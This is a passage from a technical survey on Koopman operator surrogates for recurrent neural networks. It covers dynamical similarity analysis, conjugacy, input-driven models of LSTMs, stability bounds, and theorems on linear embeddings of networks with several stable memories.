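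The surrogate's average squared error was much lower here, at 0.0056, which corresponds to about 7.5% of the length of the state vector. Its classifications agreed with the network's on more than 97% of the 145 beats compared, but all of these beats were normal. A surrogate that turned every state into that of an average beat would probably score about as well, since the network accepts most normal beats. The network's few mistakes, normal beats with an error of around 90, also appeared with the surrogate, which is more informative than the overall agreement. The recorded states have 64 entries, so K describes only one of the LSTM's two state vectors and leaves out information that the network carries forward.

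The eigenvectors gave a clearer result than the agreement figure. Naiman and Azencot projected the final hidden states onto one complex pair of eigenvectors at a time and used the network to reconstruct a beat from each projection. One pair reproduced the minimum near step 3, another the stretch from step 35 to 75, a third the maximum at step 103, and a fourth the smaller peak near step 133. The principal components of the states, the directions of greatest variation, did not isolate these features, so the fit to successive states found structure that variation alone did not reveal. Because Naiman and Azencot selected the four pairs by the size of the projections, not by their eigenvalues, the result is evidence about useful directions in the state space more than about memory or stability.

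They also infer that the network represents abnormal and normal beats similarly, because the two classes overlap when projected onto the five dominant eigenvectors. But the classes are better separated in the full hidden state, and even in the first five principal components, so the network retains a distinction that the five eigenvectors leave out.

### Comparing two networks through their surrogates

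Surrogates can also help to decide whether two networks solve a task in the same way. Networks that start training from different random weights spread their activity over their units differently, so comparing their matrices entry by entry is meaningless. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits a surrogate to each network and then looks for the rotation or reflection that makes the two matrices most alike:

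d(K₁, K₂) = minimum over Q of ‖K₁ − Q K₂ Qᵀ‖.

Here Q ranges over the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a space without stretching it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Q appears on both sides because applying it to only the present state or only the next state would change the dynamics.

The surrogates in DSA use delay coordinates built from the whole state. The analyst keeps only the r strongest directions and rescales them to equal variance before fitting K. After this rescaling, two recordings that originally differed only by an invertible linear change of coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection, which Q can undo, provided no direction was dropped.

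Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units each to store three bits, varying the architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed. Such networks solve the task with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes analysis, a standard method that rotates one set of states onto another, grouped the networks by architecture. The distances between networks under Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) were close to zero, and a classifier given those distances identified the architecture only slightly better than chance.

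This agrees with earlier fixed-point analyses of the same task, but shared inputs and outputs may explain part of the similarity. All 240 networks received the same 64 input sequences and had to produce the same three outputs, and on average three directions accounted for 96% of the variance in their states. Surrogates fitted to the output signals alone might also look alike.

Hand-built systems gave a cleaner test because their dynamics are known. When Ostrow and colleagues distorted a network's ring of stable states without breaking it, the distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on an angular scale from 0 to π. When they gradually closed an open line of stable states into a ring, the distance from the line stayed near zero, then jumped to almost π/2 shortly before the ring was complete. Procrustes analysis did not detect the change from line to ring.

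### What the comparisons found in trained networks

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, used DSA to follow how networks learn a task made of several simpler ones. They trained 72 networks in each of several conditions. Some networks learned the whole task at once, while others first practised one or more of the subtasks and then had their recurrent weights frozen. Earlier work predicted that networks which had practised more subtasks would have dynamics closer to those of an unrestricted network. DSA reproduced this order coarsely, with untrained networks the farthest away, while Procrustes analysis and another geometric measure did not. DSA separated networks with no practice, partial practice and full practice, but did not distinguish partly trained networks by the number of subtasks they had practised.

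They also compared the DSA distance between two networks with the difference in their accuracy. Over 3,456 pairs, the correlation was positive and statistically very clear but weak, and distance explained only 12% of the variation. A small DSA distance is therefore weak evidence that two particular networks perform equally well.

In Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture and a type of state-space model, most trained networks by contrast had dynamics close to those of untrained ones. Guilhot and colleagues therefore suggest that Mamba learns simple tasks mainly in the layers that read out the hidden state, though they call the result exploratory. The networks furthest from the untrained ones were those in which only the input weights could change. DSA may be responding to the way inputs enter the network, because it fits K to the states alone and so attributes every change in them to the dynamics.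 *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a variant that separates a system's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs before comparing systems.

DSA can also sort a large collection of networks before a few are studied closely. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* trained 90 networks to report whether three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, add up to a multiple of three. The networks were widely spread on a map of their DSA distances, and examining individual networks revealed at least five solutions. One network kept a running total in the timing of an oscillation. Others moved between fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line, and a fifth used a fast oscillation with nine groups of end states. The distances helped to choose which networks to examine, but the explanations came from plotting their states.

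Comparing many networks requires a fast method, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of networks. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) replace the slow search for Q and choose the number of directions r automatically, by estimating which singular values stand out from noise. The original search restores exact orthogonality after every update, whereas their preferred alternative lets Q deviate slightly from orthogonality and corrects this during the search. They measured a speed-up of about 15 times on the ring tests, although their discussion gives 150 times for one of them. When one matrix was an exact rotation of the other, the new search also found the correct distance of zero more often. Some small positive distances in earlier comparisons could therefore have come from an incomplete search.

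### When do two networks have the same dynamics?

DSA aims to measure how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two update maps F and G are conjugate if there is a one-to-one relabelling q of the states, continuous in both directions, such that

q(F(h)) = G(q(h)) for every state h.

For conjugate networks, updating the hidden state and then relabelling it gives the same result as relabelling it and then updating. These networks have the same number of fixed points, cycles and basins, whatever their hidden states look like.

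Conjugacy carries eigenvalues from one system to the other. If φ is an eigenfunction of G with eigenvalue λ, then the function φ(q(h)) is an eigenfunction of F with the same eigenvalue, because

φ(q(F(h))) = φ(G(q(h))) = λφ(q(h)).

So two networks with different Koopman eigenvalues cannot be conjugate, provided that the eigenvalues are compared on observables that correspond under q. Without this condition, conjugate maps can have different eigenvalues. For example, the maps h → 0.5h and h → 0.8h are conjugate, because raising |h| to the power 0.322 and keeping the sign turns one into the other. If every continuous observable is allowed, both maps have every number between 0 and 1 as an eigenvalue. Restricting the dictionary to h leaves only the eigenvalue 0.5 for the first map and 0.8 for the second.

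The same example shows that conjugate maps can decay at different speeds. The first map reduces a starting value to below 1% of its original size in 7 steps and the second takes 21, a difference that matters when studying memory. A stricter definition requires both q and its inverse to be differentiable. This preserves the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each fixed point, so the two maps no longer count as equivalent.

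In the other direction, equal eigenvalues guarantee conjugacy only in special cases. For example, if two linear maps on the same number of variables have the same eigenvalues and none are repeated, a linear change of coordinates turns one map into the other. Behrad and colleagues built two nonlinear systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. Their method told the systems apart, while a faster method that compares only eigenvalues struggled, and they counted this as an advantage. But if the systems had been linear with no repeated eigenvalues, they would have been conjugate, and a measure of conjugacy should have treated them as the same.

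Two nonlinear systems can have equivalent Koopman operators without being conjugate. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) gives an example in which each state is a sequence of symbols that extends forever in both directions, and each update shifts the sequence by one place. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. When the symbols are random and equally likely, the two Koopman operators differ only by an infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation. But the shift leaves a sequence unchanged only if all its symbols are equal, so the first system has two fixed points and the second has three, and no relabelling of states can match them. Trained networks that settle into a few stable states behave very differently from these shifts, but the example rules out any general theorem that a DSA distance of zero implies conjugacy.

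### Why the distance can mislead

A large distance is not reliable evidence of a difference either. For example, the state of the one-neuron network h → tanh(2h) can be described by u = h + h³ instead of h. This is a smooth relabelling, so the dynamics are conjugate to the original. For states spread uniformly over −1 ≤ h ≤ 1, the best single multiplier is 1.23 for h and 1.29 for u. A rotation or reflection cannot change a matrix with one entry, so the distance formula gives 0.06 instead of zero.

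The comparison can just as easily make different systems look identical. After the neuron has settled, its fitted multiplier is exactly 1, the same as for a map that leaves every state unchanged. The distance between the two is therefore zero, although the neuron has only three fixed points and every state of the other map is a fixed point.

Godara and colleagues identify the general reason why an orthogonal matrix Q can fail to match two surrogates. A relabelling q turns each observable v into v(q(h)), and this transformation should connect the two surrogates. It is orthogonal only if q preserves the distribution over which the observables are averaged. Most relabellings stretch some regions and compress others, and then no orthogonal Q matches the surrogates. Most orthogonal matrices also do not come from a relabelling, because a relabelling always turns the product of two observables into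 the product of the relabelled observables, and an arbitrary rotation does not.

They tested DSA on one-dimensional maps with a conjugacy they had constructed. They first compared a simple contraction with relabelled copies of itself in delay coordinates, the setting for which DSA was designed. The distance, divided by √r, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger. They then wrote the same maps in two dictionaries, one of sines and cosines and one of polynomials. The DSA distances across the two dictionaries had a correlation of only 0.67 with those within a single dictionary.

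Their replacement, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts from a candidate relabelling q. Least squares gives the matrix P that expresses the second dictionary, evaluated at q(h), in terms of the first dictionary at h. The distance is the smallest value of

‖P K₁ − K₂ P‖ / ‖P‖

over all candidates. It stayed below about 0.08 in the contraction test, and the correlation in the dictionary test was 0.98. But Godara and colleagues gave CSA a family of candidates that contained the correct one, and each map had a single variable. For a network with 256 units, the search would have to cover invertible maps of 256 variables, and a poor choice of candidates could hide a real conjugacy.

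Since a trained network's update map is known, one can also search for the relabelling without a surrogate. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, train a neural network to learn a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that aligns the directions of motion in two continuous-time models, by default ignoring speed. This avoids the error of a finite dictionary and produces the relabelling itself, which one can inspect. They applied the method to recurrent networks fitted to recordings of human brain activity and found cycles in the networks that agreed with an earlier numerical analysis.

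The findings on three-bit memories and subtasks stand despite these objections, because fixed-point analysis and known training histories supported the same conclusions. But a DSA distance needs such support, because neither a small nor a large value establishes whether two networks are conjugate.

### Networks built from a surrogate

Instead of fitting a surrogate to a finished network, one can build the network out of a surrogate. In *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks*, Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues (2024) do this without gradient descent, the usual method of training. They first choose the weights of a hidden layer at random, using pairs of states from the data. Each neuron's weight vector points from one state of a pair to the other, and pairs between which the dynamics change steeply are more likely to be drawn. The outputs of these neurons form the dictionary. EDMD then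 gives K, and a fitted matrix C recovers the original coordinates. Without inputs, the finished network is

h(t+1) = C K tanh(W h(t) + b),

where W and b are the random weights. A second random layer and another fitted matrix handle inputs. Because nothing is propagated backwards through time, the method avoids the exploding and vanishing gradients that make recurrent networks hard to train. Bolager and colleagues report forecasts of comparable accuracy to those of conventionally trained networks, with much shorter training times.

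The method needs recorded states of the system the network should imitate, or enough delayed measurements to replace them. It does not apply directly to tasks such as translation, where the network must learn its hidden states during training. Where the method does apply, K has a definite role in the network, unlike a surrogate fitted afterwards.

Even so, the eigenvalues of K do not determine what the network does over many steps, because C and the tanh layer re-project the state at every step. A network built from a Koopman matrix can therefore have attractors that the matrix lacks.

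## What changes when the network is driven by inputs?

The Koopman operator turns an observable g into g(F(h)), its value one step later. This assumes that the current state alone determines the next one. In a network that receives words or sensor values, the next state is F(h, x), so g(F(h, x)) depends on x as well as h. Suppose the one-neuron network receives an input, so that h → tanh(2h + x). The state 0.5 then moves to 0.76 if x is 0 and to −0.76 if x is −2, and no single operator on functions of h can produce both values.

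Naiman and Azencot avoided the problem by assuming that the inputs follow a dynamical system of their own. Other methods model the input explicitly.

### Ways to include the input

The most direct method gives each input value its own operator. For a fixed x, the operator is (𝒦ₓg)(h) = g(F(h, x)). For the inputs x₁ and then x₂, the value of g after two steps is the product of the two operators applied to g, evaluated at h:

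g(F(F(h, x₁), x₂)) = (𝒦ₓ₁𝒦ₓ₂g)(h).

This is exact for every architecture, but it needs a separate surrogate for each input. A network with 256 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 10,000 DMD matrices with 655 million entries in total, and the matrices for rare words have few samples to fit. Real-valued inputs can take infinitely many values, so a separate surrogate for each value is impossible.

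The eigenvalues of the separate matrices also no longer determine the long-run behavior. Suppose one input sends the state (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2a). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice sends any state to zero. But if the inputs alternate, starting with the first, b quadruples every two steps.

A construction by Korda and Mezić keeps a single operator by making all future inputs part of the state. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, apply it to LSTMs. The extended state is (h, x₁, x₂, x₃, …), and one step turns it into

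(F(h, x₁), x₂, x₃, x₄, …).

The extended state determines its own successor, so the Koopman operator exists and is exact, for gated networks too. The price is a state with infinitely many coordinates. In practice, the dictionary contains functions of h and the current input only, and the fit ignores the rows that would predict later inputs. With the raw state as dictionary, this leads to DMD with control:

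next h ≈ A h + B x.

Least squares fits both matrices together as [A B] = Y Z⁺, where each column of Z stacks a state on top of the input that arrives with it. For a plain tanh network with zero-mean Gaussian states and inputs, the identity that gave K = DW without inputs now gives A = DW and B = DU, which are the trained weights scaled by the average slopes in D.

### Why gates are difficult for an additive model

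In DMD with control, an input adds the same vector Bx to every state. A gate instead multiplies the state by a number that depends on the input. The cell state of an LSTM follows

next c = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ c̃,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, c̃ is the candidate for new content, and the gates f and i take values between 0 and 1. The input affects all three.

An LSTM reduced to one cell with only a forget gate illustrates what the additive model loses. Its update is next c = σ(x)c, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so an input of 4 keeps 98.2% of the content and an input of −4 keeps 1.8%. If both inputs are equally common and the sampled values of c are symmetric about zero, fitting Ac + Bx by least squares gives A = 0.5 and B = 0. The surrogate therefore halves c at every step regardless of x, although in the LSTM x alone determines whether the cell keeps or loses nearly all its content.

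A bilinear model adds products of the inputs and the observables:

next Ψ ≈ AΨ + B₀x + x₁B₁Ψ + … + x_mB_mΨ.

Ψ is the lifted state, written as a column, and x₁ to x_m are the coordinates of the current input. For the cell, the fit is next c ≈ 0.5c + 0.1205xc, which is exact at both sampled inputs. It is wrong at other inputs because the gate saturates, while the product term is linear in x. The table shows the value of c after ten steps with a constant input, starting from c = 1.

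| Input | True cell | DMD with control | Bilinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.834 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 45.2 |

Products of state and input also appear in networks without gates once the dictionary contains nonlinear functions. If the next value of h is 0.5h + x, then the next value of h² is 0.25h² + hx + x², which includes the product hx. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result by Iacob, Tóth and Schoukens that an accurate lifted model of a nonlinear system with inputs must be at least bilinear. The overview adds that the additive model often works well in practice, but without guarantees for the true system.

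One can build a bilinear model by fitting one matrix for zero input and one for each unit input, then interpolating between them. Strässer and colleagues describe a version for physical systems in which part of the error shrinks with the square of the time between samples. Sampling faster reduces this error, but a trained network's time step is fixed. In the one-neuron network, the state 0.5 moves to 0.762 for x = 0 and to 0.964 for x = 1. The straight line through these values predicts 0.56 for x = −1, but the true next state is 0.

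### An LSTM that forecasts electricity load

Termehchi and colleagues used DMD with control to estimate how much a trained network's forecasts worsen when its inputs change. Their network has two LSTM layers of 128 units each and a linear output layer. It takes 96 hourly measurements of a Californian facility's electricity use and forecasts the next 24. They trained it on the first 70% of a year of data, validated it on the next 20% and tested it on the last 876 hours.

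Each layer has a hidden state and a cell state with 128 entries each, so the full state s has 512 entries. Termehchi and colleagues recorded the states on the test data and fitted a model to each layer, treating the first layer's hidden state as the second layer's input. They then combined the two models into one with a 512 × 512 matrix A:

s(t) ≈ A s(t−1) + B x(t).

They represent a change in the data as a disturbance d(t) added to the input. If the linear model holds exactly and both runs start from the same state, the difference δ between the disturbed and undisturbed states follows

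δ(t) = A δ(t−1) + B d(t).

The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which such a system can amplify a disturbance. Measure a whole sequence by the square root of its summed squared entries, written ‖d‖, and let C be the matrix that selects the upper layer's hidden state. The norm is then the maximum, over all frequencies ω, of the largest singular value of

C(e^{iω}I − A)⁻¹B.

Termehchi and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that if ‖d‖ is at most α, the deviation of the hidden state over the whole sequence is at most this norm times α. The deviation at any single step has the same bound. The theorem assumes that the linear system is stable, which they consider reasonable for a well-trained LSTM.

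A corollary extends the bound to forecasts, which change by at most e. If the correct answer changes by β and the average size of the error before the disturbance is E, the mean squared error changes by at most 2E(β + e) + (β + e)².

Termehchi and colleagues tested three kinds of disturbance: uniform random values, values of fixed size with random signs, and a smoothed mixture of small and large values. The maximum size ranged from 0.08 to 2.55 kW. The root-mean-square error rose by 0.05 to 2.7 kW, and the change in loss never exceeded the bound. A competing bound, based on a distance between probability distributions, was looser and applied only to disturbances below about 0.35 kW.

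These tests provide little evidence about the surrogate, because much of the bound doesn't depend on it. The disturbance also shifts the load that the network has to forecast, so β is as large as ‖d‖. Over 96 hours at 2.55 kW, ‖d‖ can reach √96 × 2.55, or about 25 kW, which is nine times the largest increase in error. At that setting, the bound would almost certainly have held even with the network's response set to zero.

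A second experiment gives better evidence that the surrogate is useful. Termehchi and colleagues added a correction V s(t−1) to the network's input and chose the matrix V by convex optimization on the surrogate to reduce the effect of disturbances on the state. They computed V for the 50 state directions that respond most to the input. In ten trials per type of disturbance, with the correct answers unchanged, the correction reduced mean squared error by an average of 75% for fixed-size disturbances and 59% for uniform ones. They measured these reductions on the LSTM itself, so the result holds even if the surrogate is too inaccurate for a proof.

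### The missing surrogate error

The proof of Theorem 1 treats the surrogate's response to a disturbance as the network's. The bound omits the surrogate's error, so it can be too small when the surrogate fits poorly.

The forget gate is an extreme case. Its surrogate has B = 0, so the H-infinity norm is zero and the theorem would imply that the input has no effect. But in the real cell, changing the input from 4 to −4 reduces the share of content retained from 98% to 2%.

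To repair the bound, write the network's update exactly, with r for the one-step residual:

F(s, x) = A s + B x + r(s, x).

Let ŝ be the state in the disturbed run. Subtracting the undisturbed run from the disturbed one gives

δ(t) = A δ(t−1) + B d(t) + w(t),

w(t) = r(ŝ(t−1), x(t) + d(t)) − r(s(t−1), x(t)).

Only the change in the residual between the two runs matters, so a constant error cancels. Suppose that the residual changes by at most L_s per unit of state and L_x per unit of input, at all states and inputs that the two runs can visit. Then

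‖w(t)‖ ≤ L_s‖δ(t−1)‖ + L_x‖d(t)‖.

Let G be the surrogate's gain from input to state, the H-infinity norm of (zI − A)⁻¹B. Let g be its gain from residual to state, the norm of (zI − A)⁻¹. Over any finite run,

‖δ‖ ≤ G‖d‖ + g‖w‖ ≤ G‖d‖ + g(L_s‖δ‖ + L_x‖d‖).

Moving the terms with ‖δ‖ to the left gives

‖δ‖ ≤ (G + g·L_x) / (1 − g·L_s) × ‖d‖, provided that g·L_s < 1.

Control engineers call this a small-gain argument. A deviation in the state changes the residual, which causes a further deviation. The condition ensures that each deviation is smaller than the one before. With a constant residual, L_s and L_x are zero and only the surrogate's gain G remains.

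### The repaired bound in numbers

Take a neuron with a weaker recurrent weight, h → tanh(0.5h + x), and Gaussian samples for which the average slope of tanh is 0.8. DMD with control then gives

next h ≈ 0.4h + 0.8x.

The surrogate's gains are g = 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 and G = 0.8/(1 − 0.4) = 1.33. A constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the network from 0 to about 0.195, so over a long run the ratio of deviation to disturbance approaches 1.95. This exceeds 1.33, the upper bound on the ratio when the residual is left out, so the uncorrected bound is false for this neuron.

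Now suppose that all inputs, disturbed or not, stay within ±0.6 and that the state starts within ±0.76. The argument of tanh then stays within ±1, where the slope lies between 0.42 and 1. The residual changes with the state at a rate of 0.5 × slope − 0.4, which is at most 0.19 in size. With the input it changes at a rate of slope − 0.8, which is at most 0.38 in size. The repaired bound is

(1.33 + 1.67 × 0.38) / (1 − 1.67 × 0.19) ≈ 2.88.

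The table compares this case with others. The surrogate in its last row comes from states spread uniformly over [−1, 1] and inputs spread uniformly over [−3, 3].

| Network | Surrogate | g·L_s | G alone | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(0.5h + x), inputs within ±0.6 | 0.4h + 0.8x | 0.32 | 1.33 | 2.88 |
| tanh(0.5h + x), any input | 0.4h + 0.8x | 0.67 | 1.33 | 8.0 |
| σ(x)c, inputs within ±4, c within ±1 | 0.5c | 0.96 | 0 | 13.9 |
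| tanh(2h + x), any input | 0.65h + 0.39x | 3.9 | 1.12 | none |

A better surrogate would not help in the last row. If the neuron rests at −0.9575, a single input of 3 moves it into the other basin. The disturbance lasts one step, but the state stays about 1.9 away from its undisturbed value forever, so ‖δ‖ grows without limit as the run gets longer. A network that stores a bit until an input flips it therefore has no finite gain of this kind. The stability assumption in Theorem 1 does not exclude such networks, because it applies only to the surrogate. The surrogate 0.65h + 0.39x is stable, so the theorem would wrongly give this neuron a gain of 1.12.

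The bound needs values of L_s and L_x that hold throughout a region. These can be derived from the network's known weights, but not from samples alone. In a plain tanh network with the raw state as dictionary, the residual's Jacobian with respect to the state is SW − A, where S is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. Any upper bound on the norm of SW − A over all such S is a valid L_s. For an LSTM, the calculation must also account for the products of gates and cell states. Termehchi and colleagues do not quantify the surrogate's error, so it is unclear how much the repair would enlarge their bound or whether g·L_s is below 1.

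Analyzing the network directly sometimes gives a better bound than using the surrogate. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the deviation in the neuron with weight 0.5 is at most half the previous deviation plus the new disturbance. This bounds the gain by 2 for all inputs, which is better than either repaired bound.

### From a stable surrogate to a stable network

Control theory has two standard properties for systems with inputs. A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if the effect of its starting state dies out and bounded inputs have bounded effects:

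‖h(t)‖ ≤ β(‖h(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x‖ so far).

In this definition, β falls to zero as t grows, and γ increases from zero. Dissipativity requires a non-negative storage function V of the state, analogous to stored energy, that never rises by more than a supply rate, a chosen quadratic function of the input and the output y. With the supply rate ‖x‖² − ‖y‖², for example, the total squared output can exceed the total squared input by at most the energy stored at the start.

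A surrogate can establish ISS for the network if the residual shrinks in proportion to the state and the input:

‖r(h, x)‖ ≤ c_s‖h‖ + c_x‖x‖.

The network's next state then satisfies

‖next h‖ ≤ (‖A‖ + c_s)‖h‖ + (‖B‖ + c_x)‖x‖,

so the network is ISS whenever ‖A‖ + c_s is below 1. For the neuron with weight 0.5 and inputs within ±0.6, the constants 0.19 and 0.38 serve here too, because the residual is zero when h and x are. They give

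|h(t)| ≤ 0.59ᵗ|h(0)| + 2.88 × (largest |x| so far).

The proportional bound is the difficult part to obtain. For a bilinear model, Strässer and colleagues report a proportional bound on the estimation error that holds with a chosen probability. The projection error needs a separate bound, which is trivial only if the dictionary closes. Strässer and colleagues also describe kernel methods that bound both errors at every state in a region. *Integrating Uncertainties for Koopman-Based Stabilization* (2025) also uses a proportional bound on both errors, for systems with inputs and an unknown but bounded disturbance.

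Other work certifies only the fitted model. *On input-to-state stability verification of identified models obtained by Koopman operator* (Mei, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the true system is input-to-state stable and tests whether the fitted model is too. The test can reveal a defect in the model but proves nothing new about the system. *Safe Data-Driven Control and Dynamical Learning via Constrained Neural Architectures* (Feng and He, 2026) tests a matrix inequality that contains only the fitted matrices. This inequality limits the effect of disturbances on the surrogate, but without a residual term the limit does not extend to the true system.

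Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta (2025), in *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees*, aim to carry dissipativity from the model to the system. They learn the dictionary with a neural network, then adjust the model's matrices slightly until it is dissipative with a margin. Their theorem assumes that the true system is dissipative and that every state of interest lies close to a test sample, and its guarantee excludes states near the origin. They tested a grid of 500 × 500 states for their example, a Duffing oscillator with two variables, but a grid that dense is impossible for a state with 256 coordinates.

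The proof also has a gap. Its error terms compare the model's output and reconstructed state with the true ones at the same moment, but never the predicted next state with the true next state. For example, a system might keep its state x unchanged and output it, while the model outputs x correctly but predicts that the next state is zero. The model is dissipative for the supply rate ‖input‖² − ‖output‖², and with dense samples the theorem's numerical conditions all hold. The true system is not dissipative for this supply rate, because without input it produces the same output forever while its stored energy stays constant. This example is excluded only by assuming that the true system is dissipative, which is the property one wants to prove.

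Adding the residual would close the gap. Let z be the lifted state and V(z) = zᵀPz the model's storage function, with P a positive definite matrix. In the true system, the change in V has two further terms:

2rᵀP(Az + Bx) + rᵀPr.

If r obeys a proportional bound, now in terms of ‖z‖ and ‖x‖, with small enough constants, the model's margin covers both terms, so the conclusion follows and does not have to be assumed. This kind of margin also requires the outputs of the model and the system to match closely enough for the supply rate.

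Wu, Cao and Cao (2026), in *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control*, do include the residual, for a controller that repeats one task and adjusts its inputs after each trial. With λ below 1, the tracking error after k trials is at most

λᵏ × (initial error) + w/(1 − λ).

The budget w is the sum of the model's residual, errors in the fitted matrices, differences between starting states, and the part of each requested correction that the inputs cannot produce. For one simulated Duffing oscillator, w was 0.588 and the long-run limit on the error was 1.11. The residual's share of w came from 120,000 simulated calibration runs with the controller frozen. The guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if later runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. It covers the error from one trial to the next, whereas a guarantee for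 a recurrent network has to cover its state from one time step to the next.

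## Can one linear surrogate represent a network with several memories?

A network that stores discrete information has an attractor for each value it can store. For example, the two-bit GRU of Dabholkar and Barak has four stable fixed points. A linear surrogate with matrix K cannot have exactly four fixed points, because if K leaves two different vectors unchanged, it also leaves every point on the line through them unchanged. Its fixed points are therefore either zero alone or a whole line, plane or larger subspace.

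This does not settle the question, because the lifted states occupy only part of the space on which K acts. For the one-neuron network h → tanh(2h), they form a curve that could in principle cross a line of fixed points of K at just three places, the lifted versions of −0.9575, 0 and 0.9575. The answer depends on whether a finite dictionary can produce such a curve while closing exactly and giving different states different lifted values. A lifting with both properties is called a one-to-one linear embedding.

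### An impossibility claim and its counterexamples

Brunton and colleagues stated in 2015 that no finite closed dictionary can include the state's coordinates if the system has several fixed points. They reasoned that every finite-dimensional linear system has a single fixed point, which overlooks systems with a line of them. They did allow for linear descriptions of a single basin of attraction.

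*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) reports that Bakker, Nowak and Rosenthal found a one-to-one linear embedding in 2019 for a one-variable system with three fixed points, but the embedding was discontinuous. Bakker and colleagues conjectured that such embeddings may exist but must be discontinuous at the basin boundaries.

Liu and colleagues give a simple example for states on a line. The lifted state has two numbers, u and v, where v stays constant along a trajectory and u grows at the rate v. The fixed points divide the line into intervals, each with its own value of v (1, 2, 3 and so on). Within an interval, u is v times the time since the trajectory passed a chosen reference point. At the fixed points v is 0, so u also stays constant. A single matrix therefore reproduces every trajectory exactly. However, u goes to infinity as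 a trajectory approaches a stable fixed point, while the fixed point itself has a finite u, so states very close to a memory are mapped very far from it in the lifted space.

Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, removed the discontinuity. They started from the linear system

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x, dz/dt = 0,

whose fixed points form the z-axis. Inside it they assembled a smooth surface from complete trajectories: three quarters of the plane z = 0, three quarters of the plane z = 1, and a sheet that joins the two. The surface crosses the z-axis only at heights 0 and 1, and a smooth change of coordinates flattens it into a plane. The result is a smooth two-variable system with two isolated fixed points that a 3 × 3 matrix describes exactly. A similar construction in 20 dimensions includes the state's own coordinates,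 so the claim of Brunton and colleagues is false as they stated it.

The counterexample doesn't model a memory, though, because both of its fixed points are saddles, which repel nearly all nearby states, and many of its trajectories run off to infinity. The one-neuron network, by contrast, has several stable fixed points and has trajectories that lead from one fixed point to another. Arathoon and Kvalheim point out that either feature rules out a smooth linear embedding.

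### The theorem on collapsed limit sets

Liu and colleagues then found conditions under which the old claim is true. Their theorem is about limit sets. The limit set of a trajectory consists of the states to which it keeps returning arbitrarily closely, such as a fixed point or a cycle. Take a continuous-time system on a region in which a path connects any two states, and suppose that

1. finitely many continuous observables evolve linearly,
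2. every trajectory stays within a closed and bounded part of the region, and
3. the region contains at most countably many limit sets.

Under these conditions, the lifting maps all the limit sets to the same image. If they are fixed points, every observable has the same value at all of them. A one-to-one linear embedding is therefore impossible when there are two or more limit sets. This result does not apply to the saddle example because its trajectories violate the second condition.

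The proof compares basins, the sets of states that converge to each limit set. In a linear system, each basin is closed, meaning it contains its own boundary. The basin of the positive states in the one-neuron network is not closed, because these states lie arbitrarily close to 0, which belongs to another limit set. If the lifting kept the limit sets apart, the linear system's basins would divide the lifted region into countably many separate closed pieces. A theorem Sierpiński published in 1918 shows that a connected region cannot be divided this way.

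In *Linearizability of flows by embeddings*, Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023) reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They showed that if a connected state space contains a bounded, closed attractor whose basin is not the whole space, no continuous one-to-one linear embedding exists. This result assumes nothing about trajectories outside the basin or the number of limit sets. But it only rules out one-to-one liftings, while the theorem of Liu and colleagues also describes what happens when a lifting is not one-to-one.

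### A proof for the one-neuron network

Both results are for continuous time, but a trained network updates in discrete steps. A short argument covers the discrete-time case for the one-neuron network. Let Ψ(h) be a column vector of finitely many continuous observables on [−1, 1], and suppose the dictionary is closed under the update, meaning there is a matrix K such that Ψ(tanh(2h)) = KΨ(h) for every h.

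1. Continuous functions on a closed interval are bounded, and the network never leaves [−1, 1]. The lifted state after t steps, KᵗΨ(h), therefore stays below one fixed bound for all t and h.
2. Pick finitely many lifted states whose weighted sums include all the others. Since the powers of K keep each of them bounded, there is a constant M such that ‖Kᵗv‖ ≤ M‖v‖ for every t and every weighted sum v of lifted states.
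3. Start at a state h just above 0 and take v = Ψ(h) − Ψ(0). Because 0 is a fixed point, KᵗΨ(0) = Ψ(0), and so ‖Ψ(h(t)) − Ψ(0)‖ ≤ M‖Ψ(h) − Ψ(0)‖.
4. As t grows, h(t) converges to 0.9575, which gives ‖Ψ(0.9575) − Ψ(0)‖ ≤ M‖Ψ(h) − Ψ(0)‖. The left side does not depend on h, and the right side shrinks to zero as h approaches 0. The left side must be zero.

The same steps from below give Ψ(−0.9575) = Ψ(0), so the lifting cannot tell the two stored bits apart.

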